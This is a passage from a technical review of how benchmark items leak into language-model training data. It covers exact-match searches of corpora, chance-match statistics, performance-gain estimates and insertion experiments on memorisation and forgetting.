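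The researchers traced some of the copies to their sources. AIME problems appear on a website that publishes the competition's past papers. A blog post quotes a GPQA question, and a research paper quotes one from OpenbookQA. Most of the GSM8K copies in the January crawl came from another dataset, which includes deliberately wrong solutions to test whether models can spot the errors.

### How often the answer came with the question

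To find out what the copies contained, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini each dirty item and 850 characters of text around its rarest matching substring, and had it sort the items into four types. The table gives percentages of all dirty items, and the columns add up to slightly less than 100.

| What the document contains | Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, with the answer as in the benchmark | 72.5 | 82.6 | 58.0 |
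| Question, with the answer in other words | 4.5 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Question without the correct answer | 18.1 | 10.9 | 30.2 |
| Unrelated text that happens to match | 3.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The correct answer appeared with the question in 77% of cases in the Pile, 85% in DCLM-baseline and 64% in the January crawl. The dataset with wrong GSM8K solutions probably explains part of the lower figure for January, since GSM8K and MGSM make up about 13% of the dirty items in that crawl.

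There may be errors in both directions. The snippet extends only 400 characters to each side of the match, so it would miss an answer key at the end of a long page. It also comes from a single place in the corpus, and another copy of the same question might include the answer.

However, the reading-comprehension items may inflate the share of dirty items with answers. For SQuAD and CoQA, the researchers searched for the passage, which normally contains the answer whether or not anyone copied the question. According to the paper's detailed counts, these two benchmarks make up 28% of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline, 19% in the Pile and 9% in the January crawl. The share of dirty items with answers is also highest in DCLM-baseline and lowest in the January crawl. Three corpora are too few to prove a connection, but separate figures for questions and passages would be more useful.

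### Why a sample of the corpus is not enough

Searching only a small part of each corpus finds matches for far fewer items. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) searched samples of up to one million documents from each of four corpora for 13-word runs from 12 benchmarks in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*. In every sample, nine of the 12 benchmarks had matches for fewer than 0.3% of their items. Only 0.08% of ARC-Challenge items had matches in the DCLM sample, although about a third of the sampled items were dirty in the full search of DCLM-baseline.

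The sample size can explain most of this gap. The DCLM source that Kim and colleagues used for training has 630 million documents. If ten of them contain a certain item, a random sample of one million documents has only about a 1.6% chance of including any of the ten. The item would need around 440 copies for an even chance of detection. When Kim and colleagues later scanned all 630 million documents to remove the overlaps, they found that 0.13%, or about 820,000, shared a 13-word run with at least one item.

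### Copies of ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's training data

Benchmark items can enter training data through reinforcement learning as well as web pages. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's data for reworded equivalents of benchmark items and also found exact copies of puzzles from ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained at least 49.5% of the set, and at least 70% of the puzzles with a grid of 4 × 4 or larger.

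These figures are minimums because the researchers checked only the ten training texts whose embeddings (numerical representations of their content) were most similar to each puzzle's. The Olmo team had decontaminated its data and reported ZebraLogic scores for the model.

Olmo 3 scored 28.4% on ZebraLogic before reinforcement learning and 32.9% afterwards. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies in the data for the preceding training stage and attribute the increase to the copied puzzles. That is plausible, but the other reinforcement learning tasks could also have improved the model's reasoning. Comparing scores on copied and uncopied puzzles of the same size would help separate the two effects. The sizes need to match because larger puzzles are harder and more often copied. According to Spiesberger and colleagues, the Olmo team has since fixed the error.

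An exact search would have found these copies with very little computation. The reinforcement-learning dataset has only 483 MB of text, about 1/35,000 as much as DCLM-baseline, so there is little reason to skip it when checking for benchmark items.

### When a complete match means little

The CommonsenseQA question "Where do you buy vegetables?" also appears in DCLM-baseline, in a list of unconnected lines between "I am your friend" and a remark about exaggerating. Nothing suggests that whoever wrote the list had seen the benchmark. The question has 28 characters, fewer than the 50 that the rule normally requires, so the search must have used the whole question, and any occurrence then counts as a 100% match.

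To derive the shortest item for which a complete match is informative, let p be the probability that unrelated text at a given position reads exactly like the item, and let B = log₂(1/p) be the item's total information in bits. A corpus of n tokens should then contain about

n × 2^(−B)

copies by chance. In the Pile, where log₂ n is 38.3, this number falls to 1 when the item carries 38.3 bits. A complete match is good evidence of copying only if B is well above that.

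How far above depends on how common real copying is. Suppose the corpus contains copies of 1% of a benchmark's items, and 2% of the other items match in full by chance. Out of 10,000 items, 100 match because of copying and 198 by chance, so about a third of the matches are real copies. If 30% of the items were copied, there would be 3,000 copies and 140 chance matches, so 96% of the matches would be real copies.

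For 95% of the matches to be real when only 1% of the items have copies, the chance rate must be at most about 0.05%, or 2^(−11). This requires B ≥ log₂ n + 11. If each token carries h bits on average, the minimum length is

m = (log₂ n + 11) / h.

| Bits per token (h) | Minimum length, Pile | Minimum length, 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 tokens | 7 tokens |
| 4 | 13 tokens | 14 tokens |
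| 1.8 | 28 tokens | 31 tokens |

The first row is too optimistic, even though 8 bits per token is close to the figure from fresh text. At that average, ten tokens would carry 80 bits and should almost never recur, yet 2% of the 10-grams in fresh text occur in the Pile. Strings that are far more predictable than average cause these false alarms. If 2% of uncopied items match by chance and 1% of a benchmark's items are copied, only a third of the complete matches would be real copies. A complete match is therefore weak evidence of copying for items of ten tokens or fewer in ordinary prose, and may also be weak for items of up to about 30 tokens in formulaic wording.

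The vegetable question falls short of this standard. Suppose its six tokens, including the question mark, carry 10, 5, 2, 9, 12 and 2 bits, for a total of 40. These figures are invented but plausible for everyday words. DCLM-baseline has roughly 4 trillion (2^42) tokens, so it should contain about four copies of the question by chance. An informative match would require 53 bits. The total matters more than the length in words. "Where do you buy theodolites?" has the same number of words, but it would reach 53 bits if its last word carried 25.

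False alarms of this kind were rare overall, making up 1% of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline, or about 17 out of 1,740. But they could distort the result for a single benchmark. Only ten of the sampled CommonsenseQA items were dirty in that corpus, so a handful of coincidental matches could account for most of the benchmark's 1% dirty rate.

### Licences and stock phrases

Long matches can also be uninformative if the text is boilerplate reused in many documents, such as the Apache licence. Merrill and colleagues found 64 tokens of that licence in text generated by the largest Pythia model. The model also produced a 64-token passage of code that loads parts of Linux's sound system, and that passage appears 213,000 times in the Pile.

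Suppose a programming item consists of the 64-token licence passage and a new task of 40 tokens. The longest match has 64 tokens and covers 62% of the item, even though no document contains the task. The phrase count is more informative. At about five tokens per phrase, the item needs nine phrases, one for the licence and eight for the task, while an item copied in full would need only one.

Questions contain stock phrases too. Many AIME problems end by asking for m + n, "where m and n are relatively prime positive integers", a phrase of more than 50 characters. This probably explains why the rule marked two of the 30 AIME 2024 problems as suspicious in the Pile and four in DCLM-baseline, both of which are older than the exam.

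In other cases a suspicious item may be a copy interrupted by formatting. HellaSwag asks models to choose a sensible continuation of a short text. In DCLM-baseline, 341 of its 1,000 sampled items were suspicious and none were dirty. Many HellaSwag items come from the how-to site wikiHow, with added tags such as "[header]" and "[step]". An exact match breaks off at every tag, even if the corpus contains the rest of the article. The full list of match lengths would distinguish such an item, which has several long runs, from an AIME problem with a stock ending, which has one long run and otherwise short matches.

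### Adding the options and the answer

Adding the options and answer to the search for a short question helps most if they are hard to predict. "Supermarket" is such an obvious answer to the vegetable question that it might add only four bits, still leaving the item nine bits short of the 53 it needs. The five options in their original order would add far more, and a page that contained the question followed by all five in that order would almost certainly have come from the benchmark.

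Because many real copies omit or reorder the options, the question still needs a score of its own.

Including passages in the search can increase the number of false alarms. Kim and colleagues joined the passage, question and options before searching. BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages, had the highest match rate of the 12 benchmarks, at 11.25% of its items in one sample. They attribute these matches to the passages. A model receives the passage with the question anyway, so a copy of the passage in the training data does not reveal whether the answer is yes or no.

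### Giving rare phrases more weight

Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, a report on a small language model from the carmaker Xpeng, combine a check of the answer with weights for rare wording. They break the question into 5-grams and weight each by its inverse document frequency, a standard measure that is higher for strings that occur in fewer documents. The score is

0.75 × question overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap.

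An item counts as contaminated if its score is at least 0.8 or its answer overlap alone is at least 0.5. The researchers settle borderline cases by hand and with rules for particular benchmarks.

Under this formula, a complete copy of a question without its answer scores 0.75, just below the cut-off. The formula would therefore clear the vegetable question, which has five words and so only one 5-gram, if the answer were not nearby. It would also miss real copies that lack the correct answer, which made up 11% to 30% of the dirty items in the *Infini-gram mini* scans.

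Weighting reduces the influence of boilerplate but doesn't remove it. Under the usual formula, log₂(documents / documents containing the string), a 5-gram that occurs in a million out of a billion documents has a weight of about 10, and one that occurs in a single document has a weight of about 30, so a long licence could still outweigh a short question. The frequencies need to come from the training corpus or similar text, because a line from a licence might look rare among benchmark questions alone.

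With a corpus index, a simpler option is to report how often the longest match occurs. A passage that occurs 200,000 times is almost certainly boilerplate, while one that occurs three times is worth checking. But a high count doesn't justify dismissing a match automatically, because a popular benchmark may also have many copies.

### Stricter thresholds for short items

A developer can require a closer match for short items, as the K2-Horizon team does. This prevents a common six-word phrase from flagging a ten-word question. But it doesn't help when the whole question appears in the training data by chance, because no threshold is stricter than a complete match. Any test based on the vegetable question's own wording would flag it.

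For items shorter than the minimum length, evidence of copying has to come from the surrounding text, which might contain the options, the answer or other items from the same benchmark. An everyday question from CommonsenseQA could occur by chance somewhere in a large corpus, but ten of them on one page would be surprising. A program that records the location of each match can count the items per document without another search. Short questions without such evidence belong in a separate category, since we can't tell from the search whether they are copies.

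### Comparing with text that is too new to be in the corpus

Merrill and colleagues used Reddit posts and scientific papers as fresh text, but these are a poor baseline for exam questions, which are shorter and more formulaic.

Some published results already include a baseline for false alarms, because GPQA, AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of difficult questions from many disciplines) are newer than the Pile and DCLM-baseline. *Infini-gram mini* tested 2,239 items from these benchmarks. None was dirty in either corpus, and only eight were suspicious in the Pile and 17 in DCLM-baseline. The bulletin instead lists 0.3% of Humanity's Last Exam, or about three items, as dirty in DCLM-baseline. Either way, false alarms seem to be very rare for benchmarks like these. The result doesn't apply to CommonsenseQA, whose questions are much shorter.

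Comparing matches for the same items in an older and a newer corpus can help separate stock phrases from copies. Two of the 880 LiveCodeBench items were suspicious in DCLM-baseline, compared with 188 in the January 2025 crawl. Standard contest wording would probably have matched in both, so the increase suggests that the newer crawl contains parts of the actual problems.

A baseline needs many items to establish a low rate of chance matches. If none of 300 new questions has a complete match, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 questions without a match. A smaller baseline can still be used to adjust a benchmark's match count for chance matches. If 5% of the benchmark's items match completely and 2% of comparable new questions do, about 3% of the benchmark's items are probably real copies, though the search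 can't identify which ones.

New web text is also becoming a less reliable baseline, because language models wrote some of it. Pythia's output shared more 10-grams with the Pile than human writing did. If other models behave similarly, a recent web sample would make long matches look more normal than they are, and a cut-off based on it would miss real copies. Questions people write specifically for the baseline avoid this problem.

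## Benchmark scores: do items with long matches get answered better?

If a model has memorised the matching text and benefits from it, it should answer items with long matches better than other items. The closest test of this for a longest-match score is a November 2024 study by Singh and colleagues, which compared four ways of scoring overlap on 13 benchmarks and seven models. Four were Llama 1 models from Meta, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and three were Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion. The study searched the training corpus of each model family. All seven models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones.

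### Four overlap scores

Each score ranges from 0 to 1 and is based on matches of at least n tokens. With n = 8, which gave the best results, an item whose longest match is seven tokens scores 0. For example, an item might have 40 tokens and share two separate runs with the corpus, one of 12 tokens and one of 8.

| Score | What it measures | Ignores case and punctuation | Example item |
|---|---|---|---|
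| NGRAM-MATCH | Share of the item's 8-grams that occur in the corpus | yes | 6 of 33 (18%) |
| TOKEN-MATCH | Share of tokens that lie in any matching 8-gram | yes | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| TOKEN-EXTEND | Share of tokens that lie in any match, after extending each 8-token match as far as it goes | no | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| LONGEST-MATCH | Share of tokens that lie in the longest extended match | no | 12 of 40 (30%) |

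The last two scores can also use the mismatch budget for substituted tokens, which Singh and colleagues call a skip budget.

### The estimated performance gain

Nobody has a list of the items that truly helped a model, so Singh and colleagues judged each score by its relation to accuracy. They set a threshold, flagged the items that scored above it, and called the rest clean. The estimated performance gain is

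gain = accuracy on all items − accuracy on clean items.

The amount by which flagged items raise overall accuracy above clean-item accuracy equals the share of flagged items multiplied by the difference in accuracy between flagged and clean items. A large difference therefore gives only a tiny gain if just two items are flagged.

To choose the threshold, they calculated a z-score, which compares the gain with the random variation expected in a group of that size:

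z = gain / (σ / √N),

where σ is the standard deviation of the results on the full benchmark and N is the number of clean items. For each model and benchmark, they used the threshold with the highest z-score.

In an invented example, a model answers 60% of 1,000 items correctly, so σ is 0.49.

| Threshold | Flagged items | Clean items | Gain (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 (80% correct) | 900 (57.8% correct) | 2.2 | 1.4 |
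| Medium | 200 (80% correct) | 800 (55% correct) | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Low | 500 (65% correct) | 500 (55% correct) | 5.0 | 2.3 |

The high threshold leaves 100 well-answered items in the clean group. The low threshold flags 300 extra items that the model answers no better than clean ones. The gain stays at five points but is less certain because the clean group is smaller. The method therefore uses the medium threshold.

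For any single threshold, this z-score understates the evidence because its formula is meant for two separate samples, and the clean items are part of the benchmark. Comparing flagged and clean items directly would give a z-score of 6.5 instead of 2.9 for the medium threshold.

Searching for the best threshold inflates the z-score. A correctly calculated z-score exceeds 2 by chance about 2.3% of the time, but the highest of five independent z-scores does so 11% of the time. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their items, so the number of independent tries in a search is hard to determine. A researcher could avoid the problem by choosing the threshold on half of the items and measuring the gain on the other half.

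### Where each score found a gain

The table counts the models, out of seven, for which each score found a statistically significant gain.

| Benchmark | NGRAM-MATCH | TOKEN-MATCH | TOKEN-EXTEND | LONGEST-MATCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (23 reasoning tasks) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| HellaSwag | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| PIQA | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| TriviaQA | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
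| MMLU | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 37 | 36 | 33 | 54 |

LONGEST-MATCH detected a gain in 54 of the 91 model-benchmark pairs, and it was the only score to detect any on GSM8K, MBPP and MATH. All 11 gains on those three benchmarks come from Llama 1 models. They are not independent confirmations, because an item has the same score for every model trained on the same corpus. The four GSM8K gains, for example, come from four related models and nearly the same division of the items.

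No score showed a gain on the other three benchmarks: COPA and SIQA, which test everyday reasoning, and a set of programming contest problems. The COPA result is weak evidence because the benchmark has only 100 items. If a model answered 80% of them correctly and half were flagged, the gain would have to exceed 11 points to reach a z-score of 2.

With the best score for each benchmark, the estimated gains for the largest Llama model were 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, 18 on HumanEval, and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. The gains for the larger Pythia models were roughly 2 to 8 points.

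These gains appear at surprisingly low thresholds. For LONGEST-MATCH and the Llama models, the thresholds were 0.05 to 0.06 on BIG-Bench Hard, 0.08 to 0.09 on MMLU, 0.10 to 0.12 on GSM8K, and 0.18 to 0.22 on MATH. At a threshold of 0.08, an eight-token match flags any item shorter than 100 tokens. Many flagged items may therefore share only a short phrase with the corpus, so a gain of 10 points or more is hard to attribute to copied questions alone.

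LONGEST-MATCH generally had the advantage, but the other scores usually ranked items better on HellaSwag and PIQA. On these two benchmarks, Singh and colleagues counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer. They suspect that any familiar phrase in the correct option raises its probability, even if the phrase comes from an unrelated document. LONGEST-MATCH ignores all such phrases except the longest. The ranking improved when they counted only matches within the answer, which supports this explanation. They doubt that the extra matches found by the other scores should count as contamination.

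### Seed length, repeats and the skip budget

Singh and colleagues also tried minimum match lengths (n) of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens. On almost every benchmark, values above 8 missed items that models answered unusually well. On PIQA, raising n from 8 to 10 cut the share of items with any match from 67.9% to 33.8%. For Llama 65B on that benchmark, the largest gain found with NGRAM-MATCH was about four points when n was 10 or more, and higher when n was 8. They tried nothing below 8, so the results don't show whether 6 would have worked better.

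Singh and colleagues tried counting a match only if the string occurred at least 5, 10, 20 or 100 times in the corpus. This also missed well-answered items, or made no difference. They tested it only with NGRAM-MATCH, because the count is ambiguous for extended matches. For example, an eight-token string may occur ten times and its 16-token extension only once.

The skip budget hardly affected the TOKEN-EXTEND rankings. Rankings with budgets of 0 and 5 tokens had a rank correlation of at least 0.978 on every benchmark, where 1 means an identical order. The paper suggests this is because the budget allows substitutions but not insertions or deletions. The correlation covers all items, however, so it could hide large changes for a few altered copies. On MATH, one item's score rose by 0.54.

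### Why would eight tokens matter?

These findings are hard to reconcile with how long chance matches can be. In text newer than the Pile, 2% of 10-grams also occur in the Pile, so at least about 2% of 8-grams must too. A new 70-token question would then contain at least 1.3 matching 8-grams on average. Matches come in clusters, so some questions would have several and others none. Still, an eight-token match is weak evidence of copying, which leaves open why models answer items with such matches better.

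Real copies could be part of the explanation, since a search with n = 13 might miss a copied question that formatting and small edits have broken into short runs. Singh and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a question about the wheels needed for 57 toy cars and 73 toy motorcycles. The closest text in the corpus mentions 84 cars and 73 motorcycles. The item's score was 0.115, which corresponds to a match of about eight tokens. Of the four Llama models, only the two larger ones answered it correctly. Singh and colleagues think such a match is unlikely to be a false alarm, but larger models also solve more problems they have never seen, so this example doesn't favour either explanation.

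The flagged items may instead be easier. Items with familiar wording are often about familiar subjects, which a model can learn from many documents without having seen the question. Kim and colleagues found that training on documents with wording close to the benchmarks led to higher accuracy than training on random documents, even after they removed 13-word overlaps. Removing those overlaps would have left eight-word matches in place, but it makes memorised questions an unlikely cause of the higher accuracy.

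Item length could produce a similar effect. LONGEST-MATCH divides the length of the longest match by the length of the item, so a nine-token match gives a score of 0.18 for a 50-token problem and 0.06 for a 150-token one. The GSM8K threshold is about 0.11, so only the short problem is flagged. Short word problems probably need fewer steps, so a model could do better on the flagged group even if every match were accidental. The other scores add up all matches, and long items have more of them, so those scores should depend less on length. This would explain why gains on GSM8K and MATH appeared only with LONGEST-MATCH.

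Another result fits this explanation. On several benchmarks, the gain rose when Singh and colleagues moved low-scoring items from the flagged group to the clean group. Given how the gain is defined, this can happen only if models did worse on those items than on the items already in the clean group. Long problems with one short accidental match would have this effect. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a search through many scores could favour one that picks easy items, but they think such a score would be unlikely to work across benchmarks. A score that depends on length might well work across them, because longer items are probably harder on many benchmarks.

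On about half of the benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH and MMLU for the Llama models, larger models gained more from flagged items. On TriviaQA, HellaSwag and PIQA, larger Llama models gained less, perhaps because they already answered most clean items correctly. Differences in difficulty would produce both patterns without any memorisation, so the effect of model size doesn't show whether the models memorised flagged items. Suppose that three models of increasing size answer 5%, 60% and 95% of the easy items and 2%, 30% and 85% of the hard ones. The difference between easy and hard items grows from 3 points to 30, then shrinks to 10.

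Several tests could separate these explanations:

- Compare flagged and clean items of the same length, subject and format.
- Group items by match length. Copying predicts little advantage at lengths that are common by chance and a growing advantage above them, while familiar wording predicts an advantage even for short matches.
- Search a corpus that is older than the benchmark. It can't contain copies of the benchmark, so any gain there must come from wording, difficulty or older source texts.
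- Test models that were trained on other corpora. If they do equally well on the flagged items, the copy in this particular corpus is probably not the reason.

### Models trained on other corpora

*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, includes a comparison of the last kind. The researchers searched the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for the exact text of MMLU questions and found 24% of them. All ten models they tested did better on the matched questions, by 3.8 to 8.5 points. OLMo-2-7B's advantage was 6.2 points, and the other nine models averaged 6.0. The copies in OLMo 2's corpus seem to have made little difference, or the other models had seen copies too. At least one of them had, because its developers deliberately trained it on benchmark test sets.

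Differences between subjects probably account for some of the advantage. For each of the ten models, the overall advantage is larger than the unweighted average of the advantages within the four subject groups, which suggests that the matched questions were concentrated in easier subjects.

The same comparison on HellaSwag points more towards copying. The researchers took the items based on wikiHow articles and looked for the last sentence of the prompt followed by the correct ending. OLMo-2-1B was 4.3 points more accurate on the matched items than on wikiHow items overall. For the seven other models, the difference was 0.5 to 2.6 points, averaging 1.6. Subtracting that average from 4.3 leaves 2.7 points, a rough estimate of what OLMo 2 gained from having these passages in its corpus.

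Models that can't have seen a benchmark would make a better comparison, but they are scarce. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 12 models and 11 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, no model had a training cutoff before the benchmark's release. The researchers found a stable effect only when they chose a benchmark from the middle of the period, so that the models from before and after its release had similar abilities.

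Comparing scores on original and reworded items is another possible control, but it would miss much of the effect of leakage. In *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026), models gained 25 points on questions leaked to them in fine-tuning and 19 points on new paraphrases of those questions, so this comparison would have shown only about six of the 25 points.

### What the gain cannot detect

Singh and colleagues report only correlational results. They suggest retraining a model without the flagged text to see whether its score falls, but note that this would be expensive. *Olmo 3* reports a similar comparison for a late stage of training. Removing matched text lowered the scores on some benchmarks, including DROP and SQuAD. On GSM8K, the model scored higher after the removal, even though the original data contained the whole benchmark, probably because the leaked copies were in a different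 format from the test. *Olmo 3* also cautions that the removal took out useful practice material, including more than 60,000 training examples related to DROP, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that the model had memorised test items.

The gain is also unreliable when a score flags almost all items or almost none. If 950 of 1,000 items are flagged, accuracy on the other 50 is so uncertain that the gain would have to be about 14 points to reach a z-score of 2. Now suppose a model has memorised only ten items completely and answers 60% of the other 990 correctly. The gain is only 0.4 points and the z-score about 0.3, so the method would miss the ten memorised items.

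The method is designed to treat matches without a score gain as false alarms. With the most lenient settings, up to about 90% of the items in benchmarks such as GSM8K had some overlap with the Pile, yet the Pythia models showed no gain. The matches may have been accidental, or the models may have been too weak to use real copies. *Excess Separability* (2026) also cites experiments by Magar and Schwartz in which models memorised benchmark items without answering them any better. The method is therefore unsuitable for choosing a threshold when a developer wants to know which benchmark items are in the corpus, for example to remove them before training a stronger model.

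### Later use of the measure

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison of LONGEST-MATCH with other scores on newer models. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), published a few months before the November paper, also used the estimated performance gain, but scored items by the share of their tokens in matching 8-grams. Its thresholds maximised the gain across three model sizes.

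| Benchmark | Items flagged | Gain, 8 billion parameters | Gain, 70 billion | Gain, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Meta could not estimate a gain for MMLU, HumanEval and MBPP because 8-gram overlap flagged too many of their items. In Singh and colleagues' study, LONGEST-MATCH did much better than token overlap on these benchmarks, so testing it on Llama 3 would have been especially useful.

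The 41-point gain on BIG-Bench Hard means that the largest model was about 43 points less accurate on the clean items than on the flagged ones. But only 5% of the items were clean, about the size of one of the benchmark's 23 tasks. If most of them came from one or two hard tasks, the gain would reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. Calculating the gain separately within each task would show whether it does.

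*HRM-Text* (2026), a report on a model with one billion parameters, uses fixed thresholds instead of searching for the largest effect. On DROP, the model scored 84.2 on the 3,632 items with at least 20% overlap and 81.1 on the 5,904 others. Its overall score was 82.3, a gain of 1.2 points over its score on the items with less overlap. The researchers count an effect as significant only if the z-scores of four overlapping groups of items all exceed 2 in absolute value.

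*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) reports an "estimated performance gain" that is calculated rather than measured, by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by 0.4. For MMLU, this gives 0.74 × 13.8% × 0.4, or about four points. The formula gives a positive gain whenever a search flags any question, even if models answer the flagged questions worse than the rest.

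*WinoWhat* contains the closest later test of match length itself, again using Llama 1 and Pythia models. It plotted the longest match of each WinoGrande item against the model's preference for the correct answer over the wrong one, and saw no correlation. Item length can't distort the result much, because WinoGrande items are all about a sentence or two long. *WinoWhat* also found complete copies of 22 of the 1,267 items in RedPajama, an open corpus that it treated as Llama 1's training data. The Llama models did not answer these items significantly better (p-values from 0.054 to 0.267).

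With only 22 copied items, though, the test could easily have missed a real effect. The models answered 70% to 77% of all items correctly, so scores on copied and other items would have had to differ by about 15 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference would require at least 460 copied items, more than a third of the benchmark.

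## Training experiments and model outputs: does a match mean the model memorised the item?

In an ordinary corpus, copied items may be easier than uncopied ones. Researchers can rule this out by picking items at random, adding copies to the training data, and comparing the trained model's accuracy on these items with its accuracy on the rest. Every inserted item has a complete match in the corpus, so these experiments show how much we can infer about the model from a complete match.

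### How many copies it takes

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, pooled questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA. They removed near-duplicates, because every benchmark contained some questions that resembled others or gave away their answers. They then kept 10,000 questions out of the training data and inserted others, with the correct answers, 4, 12, 36 or 144 times at random positions.

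The models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly compute-optimal, meaning that it gives the best model for a fixed amount of computation. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Parameters | Not inserted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
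| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies raised accuracy by 6 points in the smallest model and 16 in the largest.

More training data weakens the effect. With 12 copies of each question, the 124-million-parameter model gained 18 points when it trained on twice the compute-optimal amount of data, but gained nothing measurable at 15 times the compute-optimal amount. To test whether the model was forgetting the copies, Bordt and colleagues inserted them all early in training, between one and two times the compute-optimal amount. After training the model on another five times the compute-optimal amount of new text, they found no advantage, even for questions with 144 copies. The new text was essential, because part of the effect persisted when the model instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens.

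They also inserted four benchmarks, four times each, into the training of a partly trained OLMo-7B. Its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, although about two points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA.

The result for 144 copies is less certain than it first appeared. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the early-insertion experiment with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. After further training of five times the compute-optimal amount, the effects of 4 and 144 copies were still statistically significant, but those of 12 and 36 copies were not. They attribute this pattern to differences between the groups of questions.

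The timing of the copies also matters. In the same model, 144 copies spread throughout training raised accuracy by 19 points, even though the model trained on seven times the compute-optimal amount of data. Four copies raised it by about one point. Developers usually shuffle web text before training, so spread-out copies are the more realistic case. The finding that models forget 144 copies therefore shouldn't be applied to a benchmark with 144 copies scattered across the web.

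The *Hubble* experiments support both patterns. Models with one and eight billion parameters memorised a text less strongly when the same number of copies appeared in a corpus of 500 billion tokens rather than 100 billion. Separate runs, using only one-billion-parameter models, showed that a model can forget texts that appear only early in training.

Large models are often trained on an amount of data much closer to compute-optimal than small models are. For Llama 3, 15 trillion tokens is about 94 times the compute-optimal amount at 8 billion parameters, 11 times at 70 billion, and 1.9 times at 405 billion. Results from models trained on more than five times the compute-optimal amount therefore don't cover the largest Llama 3 model, which also has the most capacity to memorise.

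Bordt and colleagues estimate forgetting in such models from weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every training step. With a constant learning rate γ and weight decay λ, a fraction (1 − γλ)^T of an update's direct contribution remains after T steps. If γ is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, 5% remains after 100,000 steps. This calculation suggests that OLMo-7B has forgotten the first 40% of its training data, but Llama 3 405B only the first 10%. In their experiments, models forgot faster than the calculation predicts.

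The longest match has the same length whether the training data contains one copy of an item or 144, so match length alone can't predict memorisation. Once a search finds a complete match, the most useful figure to add is the number of copies, which a corpus index can provide. Only the developer is likely to know when the copies appeared in training.

### When the model has to write the answer

A model needs only a slight preference for the right option to answer a multiple-choice question, but a written solution to a mathematics problem may require hundreds of correct tokens in a row. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained separate models with 34 to 344 million parameters on corpora containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The test set has 5,000 problems with solutions, or about 1.4 million tokens.

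The models scored about as low as uncontaminated ones when their training data contained ten or fewer copies of the MATH problems, but their scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorised the solutions. But models this small solve hardly any MATH problems unless they have trained on copies, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement in ability.

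These copy counts are hard to apply to large corpora. One hundred copies amount to 140 million tokens, about 21% of the training data for the smallest model and 2% for the largest. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, they would make up about 0.001%.

A single copy had a clearer effect on the model's loss, its average prediction error per token. Almost all models trained with at least one copy had a lower loss on the test set than the estimated minimum for a model of any size trained on an uncontaminated corpus. Some of this reduction may come from learning the format of MATH solutions rather than their content. Still, loss can reveal contamination before the score changes.

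Later training can hide or reverse the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned the models on MATH's separate training problems. This improved predictions on the test problems for models trained on fewer than ten copies of those problems and worsened them for models trained on more, apparently because the models lost some of the memorised solutions.

Temperature was the setting that most affected memorised answers. Raising it from 0, where the model always picks the likeliest token, to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with few copies, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Accuracy fell most on long solutions. For the largest model with 316 copies, it fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

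Schaeffer and colleagues describe this with a formula for the loss at token t of a solution:

loss ≈ E + A × t^(−α).

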